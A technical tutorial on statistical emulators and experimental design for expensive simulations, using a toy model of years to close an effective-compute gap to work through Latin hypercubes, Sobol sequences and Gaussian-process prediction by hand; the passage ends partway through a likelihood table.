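# Statistical emulators and experimental design for expensive simulations of AI development

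## What an emulator is

A statistical emulator is a fast approximate model of a slow computer simulation. Researchers run the simulation a limited number of times, fit a statistical model to the results, and use that model to predict the simulation's output at settings they have not tried. Experimental design is the study of which settings to run when there is time or money for only a few dozen or a few hundred. Both developed in the 1970s and 1980s for engineering and nuclear-safety codes, and climate scientists and energy modellers have since adopted them. They could also help people who simulate AI development, since some of those simulations are too slow or expensive to run many times.

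The slow program is the *simulator*. The numbers and choices that a user sets before starting it are its *inputs*, the quantities it produces are its *outputs*, and one execution at one setting of the inputs is a *run*. *Definition of Term*, a glossary page for the software package mogp-emulator, uses a nuclear reactor as its example. The inputs specify the flow of gas through the reactor, and the output is the average temperature at which the core settles. In a simulation of AI progress, one input might be the yearly growth of spending on chips, and the output might be the year in which AI systems can do a given share of office work.

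Mathematically, a simulator is a function, y = f(x), where x is the list of inputs and y is the output. Anyone with the code can read f, but if the program has many thousands of lines, the only way to find y at a particular x is to run it. Some simulators also draw random numbers, so two runs at the same inputs give different outputs. O'Hagan (2004) points out in *Bayesian Analysis of Computer Code Outputs* that these simulators can still be treated as functions if the seed, the number that starts the random sequence, is counted as one more input.

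### An example anyone can compute

One very small simulator will do for trying out the methods:

y = G / g

G is a gap in *effective compute*, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. It is measured in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so G = 6 is a millionfold gap. The second input, g, is the number of orders of magnitude gained each year, and y is the number of years needed to close the gap. If G = 6 and g = 1.5, then y = 4. These numbers are illustrative, not a forecast.

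A single division is a useful stand-in for a slow program because its true value is known at every setting. Checking an emulator's prediction against a real simulator requires another run, while here it takes a moment's arithmetic. Statisticians routinely use simple formulas this way. Helton and Davis (2002), in *Latin Hypercube Sampling and the Propagation of Uncertainty*, a report for Sandia National Laboratories, compared two ways of sampling inputs on a pair of short formulas because long-running models are inconvenient for such comparisons. O'Hagan explains emulators with the function x + 3 sin(x/2) and asks the reader to imagine that each value takes minutes to compute.

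Testing on a known formula can also reveal errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. Robert Gramacy's textbook chapter *Historical Perspective* uses a nine-input formula for the weight of an aircraft wing. Gramacy computed the weight at 1,000 settings and fitted a regression, a weighted sum of the inputs and their products, using an automatic procedure to choose which terms to keep. The procedure usually drops the term that combines the wing's aspect ratio with the load it must bear. Gramacy could tell this was an error because the formula contains that interaction.

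G/g is awkward because halving g doubles the answer, so the curve steepens as growth slows and rises without limit as g approaches 0. The inputs also interact, so one more order of magnitude in G adds two years when g is 0.5 but only four months when g is 3.

### The cost of trying everything

Exploring a simulator by running it at every combination of inputs on a grid becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. If a simulator has ten inputs and takes three hours a run, ten levels of each input make 10 billion combinations, which would take about 3.4 million years to run. A thousand machines working in parallel would still need 3,400 years. Three levels of each input make 59,049 runs and 20 years of computing. Two levels make 1,024 runs and 128 days of computing, but they cover only the corners of the input space.

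A hundred runs take twelve and a half days. The choice of a hundred runs follows a common rule of thumb. *An overview of history matching with emulation and hmer*, a tutorial for an emulation package, gives ten runs per input as the typical minimum.

Grids are a wasteful way to explore, and random sampling of the inputs does better. But some questions need a great many runs under any scheme. A sensitivity analysis, which works out how much of the variation in an output comes from each input, may take millions of runs by standard methods, and O'Hagan notes that even a simulator that needs only one second would be busy for more than eleven days to complete one million. The waiting time depends on both the run time and the question:

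| Time for one run | 100 runs | 1 million runs | 10 billion runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 0.1 seconds | 17 minutes | 116 days |
| 1 second | 100 seconds | 11.6 days | 317 years |
| 3 hours | 12.5 days | 342 years | 3.4 million years |

Emulation reduces the number of simulation runs needed to answer a question. O'Hagan estimates that a few hundred runs with an emulator typically match the accuracy of direct sampling with hundreds of thousands.

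### From a few runs to a prediction

In this example, G is fixed at 6 and each division G/g is treated as if it took three hours. Runs at g = 0.5, 1 and 2 give 12, 6 and 3 years. Joining these three points with straight lines gives estimates of 4.5 years at g = 1.5, where the true answer is 4, and 9 years at g = 0.75, where the true answer is 8.

Like an emulator, the joined-up line predicts outputs at settings that nobody ran, but it gives no indication of how wrong the 4.5 might be. O'Hagan defines an emulator as supplying a whole probability distribution for the simulator's output at each setting, with a best guess in the middle and a spread around it. He sets two requirements for that distribution. At a setting that the researcher has already run, it should return the known output with no spread (for a simulator without randomness). Everywhere else, the best guess should be a plausible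 continuation of the runs, and the spread should be realistic. It is easy to check that an emulator reproduces its own runs, but checking the spread requires new ones.

A hundred runs can be enough to learn a lot about a simulator with ten inputs, for two reasons. First, many simulators respond smoothly, so a run at g = 1 is strong evidence about the output at g = 1.05. Second, in O'Hagan's experience, models never respond strongly to all their inputs. Two hundred runs cover 25 dimensions very sparsely, but if only five of the 25 inputs matter, the same runs cover those five quite densely. If the simulator's output jumps abruptly, or nearly every input matters, a hundred runs may not be enough.

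Gramacy's wing example shows how much an emulator can reduce the number of runs needed when conditions are good. Mapping wing weight against two of the inputs directly from the formula took 10,000 evaluations. A Gaussian process emulator fitted to 1,000 runs scattered over all nine inputs produced a map that looked identical. The same 1,000 runs can be used to map every other pair of inputs, whereas mapping all 36 pairs directly would have taken 360,000 evaluations.

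An emulator also has to be faster than the simulation to be useful. The hmer tutorial puts the usual speedup at several orders of magnitude. Emulators are also called *surrogates* or *metamodels*. Gramacy tends to avoid "emulator" in conversation because computer engineers use it for software that imitates another machine's hardware, and that kind of emulator is slower than the original.

To build an emulator, the researcher chooses input settings, runs the simulator at each one, and fits the emulator to the results. The researcher then runs the simulator at new settings and checks whether its outputs fall within the emulator's predicted ranges as often as they should. If the emulator does badly, the researcher adds runs where it did worst and fits it again. Only after it passes this test does the emulator replace the simulator in the task that needed many runs, such as a sensitivity analysis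 or a search for inputs that reproduce an observation.

### Emulator, simulator and world

In the example with three runs, the emulator gave 4.5 years at g = 1.5, while the simulator gives 4. O'Hagan calls uncertainty about what the code would produce *code uncertainty*. More runs reduce it, and enough runs nearly eliminate it.

Now suppose that in the real world effective compute grows by 1.5 orders of magnitude a year for two years and then slows to 0.5. After two years half of the gap remains, and closing it takes another six. The true time is therefore eight years, but the simulator gives four because its formula assumes a constant rate. Extra runs would not correct this error, and even a perfect emulator would return four years. This mismatch is usually called *model discrepancy*, the gap between the simulator, at its best inputs, and the real world. The definition specifies the best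 inputs because not knowing the right value of g is a separate source of error.

Researchers can estimate model discrepancy when they have measurements of the real system. Calibration means adjusting a simulator's inputs until its outputs fit such measurements. In *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001), Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed a method that also corrects for the discrepancy that remains at the best-fitting input values. They tried it on data from a release of radiation at Tomsk in Russia and on a simulated nuclear accident. The method needs observations, and few are available when a simulation covers events that have never happened.

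An emulator's uncertainty band covers only the uncertainty about the simulator's answer, but a reader may take it for the uncertainty about the future. If an emulator gives four years plus or minus a week, the week measures how closely the emulator tracks the simulator. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) lists as one of the main drawbacks of emulators that they put an extra layer of uncertainty and assumptions between the inputs and the system under study.

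### Origins

The design half of the subject began at Los Alamos with *A Comparison of Three Methods for Selecting Values of Input Variables* (McKay, Beckman and Conover, 1979; reprinted 2000). The paper addressed codes so complex that one run could take several hours on the fastest computers of the day. Its test case, from reactor safety, simulated the loss of pressure in a straight pipe of water during the 20 milliseconds after the pipe bursts, with four uncertain inputs such as the roughness of the pipe and the number of bubbles in the water. The paper compared three ways of picking 16 runs, including the first Latin hypercube sample, which spreads the runs evenly over the range of every input. Repeating each method 50 times required 2,400 runs and seven hours of computing, which was possible because this code needed only about ten seconds a run.

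The 1979 paper did not use an emulator. It estimated the average pressure and its spread directly from the 16 runs. Prediction came ten years later, when *Design and Analysis of Computer Experiments* (Sacks, Welch and colleagues, 1989) described how to fit a fast predictor to the output of computationally intensive code. The paper treats that output as if a random process had generated it, although the code gives the same answer every time. The randomness represents the researcher's ignorance of the outputs not yet computed. This approach provides a measure of uncertainty for each prediction and a principled way to choose the inputs for the runs. The mathematics came from geostatistics, where researchers in the 1960s had developed kriging, a method for predicting values between measured locations.

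In a companion paper, Sacks, Schiller and Welch (1989) tested the new combination of design and prediction on a simulation of the chemistry of burning methane. It reduced the squared prediction error by a factor of eight to ten compared with a conventional grid-like design and a least-squares fit. This is one example with a smooth chemical model, and the size of the gain may differ for other simulators.

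### When emulation is worth the trouble

Fitting an emulator takes simulator runs, testing it takes more, and the emulator adds its own error. A researcher who can run the simulator as often as the question requires, as with G/g, should do that instead. Similarly, Helton and Davis see little reason to use Latin hypercube samples when a model runs quickly.

Many AI forecasting models are closer to G/g than to a reactor code. They have a modest number of equations that a laptop solves in a fraction of a second, so a forecaster can run the model at 100,000 sampled input settings. Emulating such a model would add error and save almost no computing time. An emulator is more useful when a language model plays each member of a simulated population, because every decision by every simulated person requires another call to the language model, and the project can run out of money before it runs out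 of time.

Models in between take about a second per run. A hundred scenarios finish in under two minutes, but a sensitivity analysis that needs a million runs takes about eleven days and has to be redone whenever someone changes an equation.

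## Choosing which simulations to run

A researcher who can run only a hundred simulations has to choose the input settings for each one. A common approach is to run the simulation with every input at its central value, then move one input at a time to its lowest and highest values while the others stay at their central values. The results are easy to explain because only one input changes at a time, but these runs give no information about what happens when two inputs change together.

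In the running example, let G range from 2 to 12 and g from 1 to 3. The central setting, G = 7 and g = 2, gives a wait of 3.5 years. Moving G alone to 12 adds 2.5 years, and moving g alone to 1 adds 3.5. With a large gap and slow growth (G = 12, g = 1), the true wait is 12 years, but someone with only these runs would add the two increases and expect 9.5. With a small gap and fast growth (G = 2, g = 3), the true wait is eight months, but the same method gives minus two months.

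The errors are worst in the corners, and as the number of inputs grows, the corners take up almost all of the space. One-at-a-time runs all lie inside the ball that just touches the faces of the box of possible settings. With two inputs, the ball is a circle covering 79% of a square. With ten inputs, it covers only 0.25% of the box, leaving 99.75% of combinations unexplored (Saltelli, 2016). A systematic review, *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (2019), found that 42% of the highly cited papers it covered explored the input space inadequately, often by varying one input at a time.

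### A five-run Latin hypercube

A Latin hypercube design changes every input in every run. A five-run design divides the range of G into five equal slices (2–4, 4–6 and so on up to 10–12) and uses the midpoints 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. The same steps for g, whose slices are 0.4 wide, give 1.2, 1.6, 2.0, 2.4 and 2.8. Shuffling the g values and pairing them with the G values gives, for example, (3, 2.0), (5, 2.8), (7, 1.2), (9, 2.4) and (11, 1.6). Every slice of each input contains exactly one run. A third input would need another shuffled set of values but no extra runs.

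In their original method, McKay and colleagues drew a random point within each slice instead of taking the midpoint. If some values of an input were more likely than others, they cut its range into slices of equal probability instead of equal width.

A Latin hypercube has an advantage over a grid when some inputs turn out not to matter. If g had no effect, a three-by-three grid of nine runs would contain only three distinct values of G, each run three times. The five-run Latin hypercube would still contain five distinct values.

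But the shuffle can go wrong. There are 120 ways to deal five g values to five G values, and one of them leaves g in rising order:

| G | g, shuffled | Years | g, rising with G | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.50 | 1.2 | 2.50 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.79 | 1.6 | 3.13 |
| 7 | 1.2 | 5.83 | 2.0 | 3.50 |
| 9 | 2.4 | 3.75 | 2.4 | 3.75 |
| 11 | 1.6 | 6.88 | 2.8 | 3.93 |

Both designs satisfy the definition of a Latin hypercube. A straight-line fit to the shuffled runs gives 0.51 extra years for each order of magnitude increase in G and 2.03 fewer years for each unit increase in g. The true slopes at the centre of the ranges are 0.5 and −1.75, so the estimates from five runs are fairly close.

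The rising design can't separate the effects of G and g, because g always equals 0.6 + 0.2G. In one fit to these runs, each order of magnitude in G adds 0.17 years to the wait and g has no effect. In another, G has no effect and each unit of g adds 0.87 years, so faster growth lengthens the wait. Both match the five outputs equally well. Here the formula shows that the second fit is absurd, but with a real simulator the outputs alone would not.

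Perfect alignment is rare, but partial alignment is common because ten inputs make 45 pairs of columns, and with few runs some pairs will be correlated by chance. Even the shuffled design above has a correlation of −0.3.

### Better shuffles

One repair is to generate many Latin hypercubes and keep the one whose two closest runs are farthest apart. Statisticians call this a *maximin* design. The closest runs are 1.41 slice widths apart in the rising design and 2.24 in the shuffled design. No five-run Latin hypercube of two inputs can do better than 2.24, because the run in the middle slice of g has a neighbour one slice away in G, and that neighbour is at most two slices away in g.

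With more runs and inputs, software has to search for good designs. *Design of Experiments for Emulations* (2025) compared three R routines on designs of 30 to 200 runs and 3 to 15 inputs, generating 100 designs for each case. The SLHD package produced the best-spaced designs at every size tested.

Spacing runs as far apart as possible is not always best for an emulator. Fitting one requires estimating how quickly the output changes with each input, and runs that are all far apart give little information about changes over short distances. *mlr3mbo* (2026), which describes a software package for optimisation with emulators, cites evidence that designs with a range of distances between runs can outperform standard space-filling ones.

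Another fix is to limit the correlations directly. Salle and Yıldızoğlu (2013), in *Efficient Sampling and Meta-modeling for Computational Economic Models*, recommend the *nearly orthogonal* Latin hypercubes that Cioppa developed in 2002. Earlier designs had no correlation between inputs, but Cioppa covered the space more evenly by allowing correlations of up to 0.03, a tenth of the value in the five-run example. These designs need 17 settings for up to 7 inputs, 33 for up to 11, 65 for up to 16, 129 for up to 22 and 257 for up to 29.

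Salle and Yıldızoğlu tested the approach on a 1982 model by Nelson and Winter in which firms compete by innovating and imitating. They varied six inputs over 17 settings and ran each setting five times, for 85 runs. Using the emulator, they identified the number of firms and the ease of imitation as the main causes of market concentration. Random sampling with ordinary regression gave the same overall result, but needed at least 2,000 runs to detect the direct effects and 10,000 to detect interactions between pairs of inputs. In a second model, in which a few firms learn how much to produce, the approach needed 660 runs, compared with 3,800 to 4,600 for random sampling.

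These savings are large, but they don't all come from the design, because the comparison also changed the fitted model from a polynomial regression to a Gaussian process. A quadratic formula in six inputs has 28 coefficients, and 17 settings can't determine them all. Identifying nonlinear effects and interactions from 17 settings therefore depends on most of the coefficients being close to zero. In the Nelson and Winter model, three of the six inputs barely mattered.

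*Sobol sequences* replace the shuffle with a fixed rule that places new runs in the largest gaps. In the running example, the first four settings are (2, 1), (7, 2), (9.5, 1.5) and (4.5, 2.5). They put one run in each quarter of each input's range and one in each quadrant of the square, and the next four land in between. A researcher can therefore stop at 4, 8 or 16 runs and have a balanced design, whereas adding a sixth run to a five-run Latin hypercube breaks its pattern. The balance depends on the number of runs, and according to *Monte Carlo Book*, powers of 2 are good choices while powers of 10 almost never are.

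Palar and colleagues report that these sequences often give more accurate emulators than random draws do, but the mathematical guarantee is weak for the numbers of runs that matter here. Owen (1998) points out in *Monte Carlo Extension of Quasi-Monte Carlo* that the standard bound on the error of an average grows with the number of runs until that number exceeds e^d, where d is the number of inputs. With ten inputs, that is about 22,000 runs. He also cites tests in which the practical advantage over random sampling usually disappeared by about eight inputs, and others in which it persisted with 360.

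### Variance and additivity

The main theorems about Latin hypercubes concern estimating the average output as the inputs vary over their ranges. McKay and colleagues proved that if the output moves in only one direction as each input increases, the estimate from a Latin hypercube has no more variance than one from the same number of random runs. G/g meets this condition, since it always rises with G and always falls with g. In McKay and colleagues' burst-pipe simulation, the standard deviation of the estimated average pressure was about a quarter of that from random sampling, so random sampling would need about 16 times as many runs to match it.

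*Large Sample Properties of Simulations Using Latin Hypercube Sampling* (Stein, 1987) showed that the gain over simple random sampling depends on how additive the function is. The output can be written as the sum of a constant, a contribution from each input on its own, and a remainder that depends on inputs in combination. When the number of runs is large, the single-input contributions drop out of the variance of the estimated mean, leaving only the remainder.

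The reason is easiest to see when the output is a pure sum, such as A(G) + B(g). Its average over the runs is the average of A plus the average of B. Every Latin hypercube visits every slice of G and every slice of g once, so how it pairs them doesn't affect that average. The logarithm of G/g is such a sum, log G − log g, and both designs in the table give exactly the same average for it. For G/g itself, the shuffled design gives an average of 3.95 years and the rising one 3.36, while the true average is 3.85.

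Over these ranges, G alone accounts for 58% of the variance in years, g alone for 36%, and their interaction for 6%. A large Latin hypercube would therefore estimate the average wait with about a sixteenth of the variance of random sampling. If a simulator's output varied almost entirely because of interactions, a Latin hypercube would have almost no advantage, but it could not do much worse than random sampling. Owen proved in 1997 that the variance of its estimate is at most σ²/(n − 1), where σ² is the variance of the output and n is the number of runs. Random sampling gives σ²/n, so with 100 runs the variance from a Latin hypercube can be at most about 1% higher.

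None of this guarantees an accurate prediction at a particular new setting. For that, the number of runs may matter more than the pattern.

### Ten runs per input

In *Choosing the Sample Size of a Computer Experiment*, Loeppky, Sacks and Welch (2009) tested when the rule of thumb of ten runs per input, taken from two 1990s papers, works. They generated artificial functions with 5, 10, 15 or 20 inputs, 50 for each case, and fitted emulators to between 7 and 20 runs per input. They measured the error by leaving out one run at a time and predicting it from the rest. They counted an emulator as useful if its average error was below 10% of the output's range.

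Each input j, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, has a weight θ_j that measures how sensitive the function is to it. The expected squared slope of the output along that input is 2σ²θ_j, where σ² is the variance of the output. The weights add up to a total sensitivity, τ. If τ is 10 and all of it comes from one input, outputs at settings a third of that input's range apart have a correlation of only about a third.

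Total sensitivity (τ) affected the emulators' accuracy much more than the number of inputs did. When τ was 10 or less, ten runs per input gave average errors of about 10% or less. At τ = 20 the emulators were barely usable. Extra runs reduced the error most when it was already low. At τ = 3, doubling the runs roughly halved the error, but with 15 inputs and τ = 20, halving it took about eight times as many runs. At τ = 40, extra runs hardly reduced the error unless a few inputs accounted for most of the sensitivity, in which case the emulators became reasonably accurate.

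Ten runs per input do not guarantee a good emulator, but they are enough to produce one for a well-behaved simulator and to show that a difficult simulator will stay difficult as runs are added. A simulation of cell signalling in yeast, with four inputs, was well-behaved. Forty runs gave an average error of 2.8% of the output range, and eighty runs halved that error.

A model of Arctic sea ice with 13 inputs was harder to emulate. With 69 runs, the average errors were all below 10%, but the largest errors for two of the four outputs were about half of the output's range. Increasing the number of runs to 157 reduced these largest errors only from 47% to 45% and from 56% to 49%.

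Harari, Bingham and colleagues (2018), in *Computer Experiments*, give a calculation relating the number of runs to the expected roughness of the output, and call it naive to assume that the sample size should simply grow in line with the number of inputs. *Optimally Emulating Smooth Functions for Bayesian Analyses* (2026) estimates that choosing runs to minimise the emulator's expected uncertainty might reduce the number needed by about a third. In that paper, the emulator's accuracy improved markedly up to 91 runs and more slowly after that.

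Modellers often run more simulations than the rule suggests. *Policy Robustness & Uncertainty in Model-based Decision Support for the Energy Transition* (2025) used 500 Latin hypercube runs for an electricity model with 30 inputs, about 17 per input. The rule gives 20 runs for G/g, although Loeppky and colleagues did not study anything with fewer than four inputs.

### Ranges, scales, categories and crashes

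The first step is to choose a range for each simulation input. If the ranges are too narrow, they may exclude the settings of interest. If they are too wide, many runs will cover irrelevant settings, and the output is likely to be harder to emulate. Loeppky and colleagues note that narrowing the input space often makes the function simpler, but that how to do this in a measured way is an open problem.

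The scale used to divide an input's range matters as much as the endpoints. Suppose g ranges from 0.1 to 3. Ten equal slices would each be 0.29 wide, and the wait would change almost fourfold across the lowest slice, from 0.1 to 0.39, but by about 11% across the highest. With one run per slice, the steepest part of the curve would get only one run. If the slices are equal on a logarithmic scale, each covers a 1.4-fold change in g. Loeppky and colleagues took logarithms of all four inputs in the yeast model. G doesn't need a logarithm because it already counts orders of magnitude.

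Some inputs are categories, such as whether a simulated government imposes a licensing rule, and have no range to slice. Numbering the categories 1, 2, 3 gives them an order and spacing they don't have. Saves, Palar and colleagues (2025) warn in *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* that coding categories as numbers can also distort later explanations of which inputs matter. A *sliced* Latin hypercube instead gives each category its own small Latin hypercube of the numerical inputs, arranged so that the small ones combine into a large one.

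Some runs never finish. In the sea-ice study, 12 of the first 81 attempts failed to converge, and only 36 of 51 runs succeeded for an ocean model studied in the 1990s. The planned number of runs should allow for such losses, but a bigger problem is that crashes may cluster, leaving a hole in the design, probably where the simulator behaves most erratically. Loeppky and colleagues suspect that erratic behaviour explains the large worst-case errors in the sea-ice emulator. It makes sense to record the settings that crashed, rather than delete them, and to treat predictions near them with suspicion.

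### Adding runs in stages

A researcher can use the results of earlier runs to choose later ones. *Simulation Experiment Design for Calibration via Active Learning* (2024) sets out the standard loop. The researcher fits an emulator to a small initial design, scores candidate settings by how useful a run at each would be, runs the simulator at the best one and refits the emulator. This repeats until the budget runs out. The initial design has to be large enough for a sensible fit, but a larger one leaves fewer runs to choose with the emulator.

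The simplest score is the emulator's own uncertainty, which for a Gaussian process grows with distance from the existing runs. An ordinary Gaussian process bases this uncertainty on the locations of the runs, and the outputs affect it only through a few overall settings such as the output's variance, so the score can easily lead to a less useful choice of run. In the five-run example, the setting farthest from every run is G = 2, g = 1, where the wait is two years and the straight-line fit is off by 1.4 years. The fit is off by 3.5 years at G = 12, g = 1, where the curve is much steeper. Other scores use the outputs more directly, for instance by favouring settings that might beat the best result so far.

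Latin hypercubes can also be extended, but not one run at a time. In the midpoint design above, cutting each slice into three leaves each old run alone in a middle third, and ten new runs can fill the outer thirds to make a 15-run Latin hypercube. *LHS in LHS* (2025) proposes a more general way to expand these designs.

*Investigating Complex HPV Dynamics Using Emulation and History Matching* (2024) describes choosing runs in waves for a large epidemic simulator. Its modellers ran 495 parameter settings at a time, using 330 to fit the emulators and 165 to test them. After each wave, they ruled out the settings whose predicted outputs were too far from real data and drew the next 495 from those that remained. As the remaining region shrank, they raised the replications per setting to 32 and later to 50. Where an emulator did badly, they added runs in that region. If it still could not represent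 an output, they set that output aside until the next wave.

### Foxes and bandicoots

*From Model-Based Screening to Data-Driven Surrogates* (Saves, Mastio and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent-based model in two stages. In this kind of simulation, many actors follow rules and the outcome emerges from their interaction. Here, bandicoots eat grass and foxes eat bandicoots on a 60 by 60 grid for 1,000 time steps, while hunters kill both species in designated zones. Each run ends with both species extinct, only the bandicoots surviving, or the two coexisting. The model has 13 inputs, including the share of grassland open to hunting and the energy a bandicoot gets from a meal.

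The first stage was a Latin hypercube of 650 settings, or 50 per input, with five random seeds at each, for 3,250 runs. Both species died out in 60% of the runs and coexisted in 13%. A linear fit explained 43% of the variance in the outcome, which the team scored as 0, 0.5 or 1. The team located the extinctions with a decision tree, which splits the runs at thresholds. If hunting zones covered more than about 31% of the grassland and the bandicoot quota exceeded 18%, nearly everything died. With fewer hunting zones, the same happened when bandicoots got too little energy from food.

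The team then narrowed three ranges by capping hunting zones at 30% and the bandicoot quota at 20%, and setting the minimum energy gain to 5. They also used the first batch to choose the number of seeds. Estimating the average outcome at a setting to within ±0.1 with 95% confidence takes (1.96 × s / 0.1)² runs, where s is the standard deviation across seeds. This averaged 20.6 runs, so they used 20 seeds.

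A new Latin hypercube of 650 settings, with 20 seeds each, gave 13,000 runs, and coexistence now occurred in 58% of them. A linear fit explained only 13% of the variance in this region, since much of what the earlier fit had captured was the difference between settings with almost no chance of coexistence and the rest. A small neural network did much better, predicting the outcome of individual runs with 80.1% accuracy.

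Always guessing "coexistence" would be right 58% of the time. Random seeds limit how accurate any emulator can be, because their effect can't be predicted. Saves and colleagues estimated this limit at 89.6%, the share of runs that match the median outcome at their own setting. The network's accuracy is therefore about 70% of the way from the naive guess to the limit.

The estimated ceiling was 95.3% in the first stage. Part of the drop to 89.6% probably reflects a region where the outcomes really are less certain, but part of it comes from the method. If a setting produces two outcomes with equal probability, the more common one will account for 69% of five runs on average and 59% of twenty, although each has a true probability of 50%. Too few seeds therefore make a simulator look more predictable than it is, and even 89.6% is probably somewhat high.

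The three new ranges together keep less than 5% of the original space. The tree had ruled out settings with both many hunting zones and a high quota, but the new ranges also exclude settings with many zones and a low quota, and settings with few zones and a high quota. Some of these may well allow coexistence, but the second emulator has no runs there.

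## Gaussian-process emulators

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Fitting one to a simulator is like drawing thousands of smooth curves at random and keeping only those that pass through the simulator's results. The remaining curves agree at the settings the researcher ran and diverge in between. Their average at a new setting is the prediction, and their spread shows how wrong it might be.

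A Gaussian process's values at any finite list of settings follow a joint normal distribution, the many-variable version of the bell curve. Standard formulas can therefore give the distribution of the output at a new setting from the outputs already computed, so there is no need to draw the curves. Robert Gramacy's textbook chapter *Gaussian Process Regression* compares the resulting uncertainty band to a string of sausages, with zero width at each run and the greatest width midway between runs.

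### Mean function, kernel and length-scales

The *GaSP vignette*, a guide to a software package for these models, writes the output as a sum of up to three parts:

y(x) = m(x) + Z(x) + ε

The mean function m(x) is a simple overall trend, Z(x) is a zero-mean Gaussian process that captures departures from the trend, and ε is random noise, which is unnecessary if the simulator is deterministic.

Many people use a constant for the trend m(x), often the average of the runs. *Managing Uncertainty in Agent-Based Demographic Models* (Hilton, 2017), a thesis on simulated populations, almost always uses a weighted sum of the inputs. A good trend leaves smaller deviations for Z to model. In the example y = G/g with G fixed, log y falls in a straight line as log g rises, so a straight-line trend fitted to the logarithms would leave no deviations.

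The kernel sets how strongly the outputs at two settings go together. The most common choice is the squared exponential. For a single input it gives two settings a distance d apart a correlation of

c = exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

where ℓ is the length-scale. The correlation is 0.61 at a distance of one length-scale, 0.14 at two and 0.01 at three. Multiplying c by a variance σ², which sets the typical size of Z, gives the covariance.

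With several inputs, each has its own length-scale:

c(x, x′) = exp(−½ Σ (x_j − x′_j)² / ℓ_j²)

The output changes quickly as an input with a short length-scale varies. An input whose length-scale is many times longer than its range has almost no effect on the emulator's predictions. The sensitivity weights θ_j that Loeppky and colleagues used are the length-scales in another form, θ_j = 1/(2ℓ_j²).

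A squared-exponential kernel assumes that the function is infinitely smooth, so that one can take its slope, the slope of its slope and so on forever. Few real simulators are that well behaved. The Matérn family of kernels relaxes the assumption. With d now measured in length-scales, its two usual members are

Matérn 5/2: c = (1 + √5 d + 5d²/3) exp(−√5 d)

Matérn 3/2: c = (1 + √3 d) exp(−√3 d)

Functions drawn from a Gaussian process with a Matérn 5/2 kernel can be differentiated twice, compared with once for Matérn 3/2. At a distance of half a length-scale, the correlation is 0.88 for the squared exponential, 0.83 for Matérn 5/2 and 0.78 for Matérn 3/2. These small differences can double the emulator's predictive uncertainty, as the example below shows.

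### The prediction formulas

Let y be the list of outputs from n runs and m the list of trend values at the same settings. Let C be the n × n table of correlations between the runs, and c(x) the list of correlations between a new setting x and each run. The emulator's prediction and its variance are

mean: m(x) + c(x)ᵀ C⁻¹ (y − m)

variance: σ² [1 − c(x)ᵀ C⁻¹ c(x)]

The prediction at x is the trend plus a weighted sum of the runs' deviations from it. The weights, c(x)ᵀ C⁻¹, tend to be larger for runs close to x. Multiplying by C⁻¹ keeps the emulator from counting the same information twice when two runs are close together.

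The second term in the variance formula is the share of the original uncertainty that the runs have removed. It is 1 at a setting the researcher has already run, so the variance there is zero. Far from every run it is close to 0, so the variance is close to σ². The outputs y affect the variance only through the estimate of σ².

### Three runs worked by hand

Take G = 12 and runs at g = 1, 2 and 3, which give y = 12, 6 and 4 years. Fix the trend at the average, 7.33, and the length-scale at 1. Neighbouring runs are one length-scale apart and have a correlation of exp(−½) = 0.607. The outer two have a correlation of exp(−2) = 0.135. The table C is therefore

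| | g = 1 | g = 2 | g = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 1 | 1 | 0.607 | 0.135 |
| g = 2 | 0.607 | 1 | 0.607 |
| g = 3 | 0.135 | 0.607 | 1 |

The departures from the average are 4.667, −1.333 and −3.333. Multiplying them by C⁻¹ gives 8.318, −5.812 and −0.934. As a check, multiplying the first row of C by these three values gives 8.318 − 0.607 × 5.812 − 0.135 × 0.934 ≈ 4.667, the first departure.

The usual estimate of σ² is the sum of each departure times its matching number, divided by the number of runs, which gives (38.82 + 7.75 + 3.11) / 3 = 16.56.

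To predict at g = 1.5, the emulator needs the correlations between that setting and the runs, and the weights they lead to:

| Run | Departure from average | Correlation with g = 1.5 | Weight | Weight × departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 1 | 4.667 | 0.882 | 0.494 | 2.303 |
| g = 2 | −1.333 | 0.882 | 0.675 | −0.900 |
| g = 3 | −3.333 | 0.325 | −0.152 | 0.505 |

The last column adds up to 1.908, so the prediction is 7.333 + 1.908 = 9.24 years. Multiplying each correlation by its weight and adding the products gives 0.9821, so the runs have reduced the variance by 98.2%. The remaining variance is 16.56 × 0.0179 = 0.296, which gives a standard deviation of 0.54 years.

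The true answer is 12/1.5 = 8 years. The prediction is 1.24 years too high, or 2.3 standard deviations, so this emulator would fail a simple test against a new run. A straight line between the two nearest runs gives 9 years, which is slightly closer. The emulator misses because the true curve is steepest at the low end of g. At g = 1 the wait falls by 12 years per unit of g, but the emulator's curve falls by only 3.8, since it levels off and returns towards the average outside the range of the runs.

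At g = 2.5 the emulator predicts 4.08 years, and the true value is 4.8. The standard deviation is 0.54, the same as at g = 1.5, because the two points are mirror images relative to the runs. It doesn't reflect that the output is harder to predict on one side of the range than on the other.

Switching to the Matérn 5/2 kernel with the same length-scale gives 9.33 years with a standard deviation of 1.17. The prediction is a little worse, but the standard deviation is more than twice as large, so the true value is now only 1.1 standard deviations away. Much of the confidence in the first fit came from assuming perfect smoothness.

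### Estimating the settings

A length-scale of 1 was an arbitrary choice. In practice, software chooses the settings by maximum likelihood, which means finding the values that make the observed outputs most probable. For a Gaussian process the logarithm of the likelihood is

log L = −(n/2) log(2πσ²) − ½ log|C| − (y − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (y − m) / (2σ²)

where |C| is the determinant of C. The best σ² for any given length-scale has a simple formula, the one used above: (y − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (y − m) / n. Putting it back into the likelihood leaves only the length-scales, and the computer searches over those numerically.

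The search balances two effects of the length-scale on the likelihood. A long length-scale makes C nearly singular, and the small determinant raises the likelihood. But it also limits the emulator to gentle curves, so if the outputs vary sharply, σ² has to be very large to explain them, which lowers the likelihood.

For the three runs, several length-scales do almost equally well:

| Length-scale | Estimated σ² | Prediction at g = 1.5 | Standard deviation | Likelihood relative to the best |
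|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.6 | 7.33 | 3.40 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 11.8 | 9.31 | 2.02 | 0.97 |
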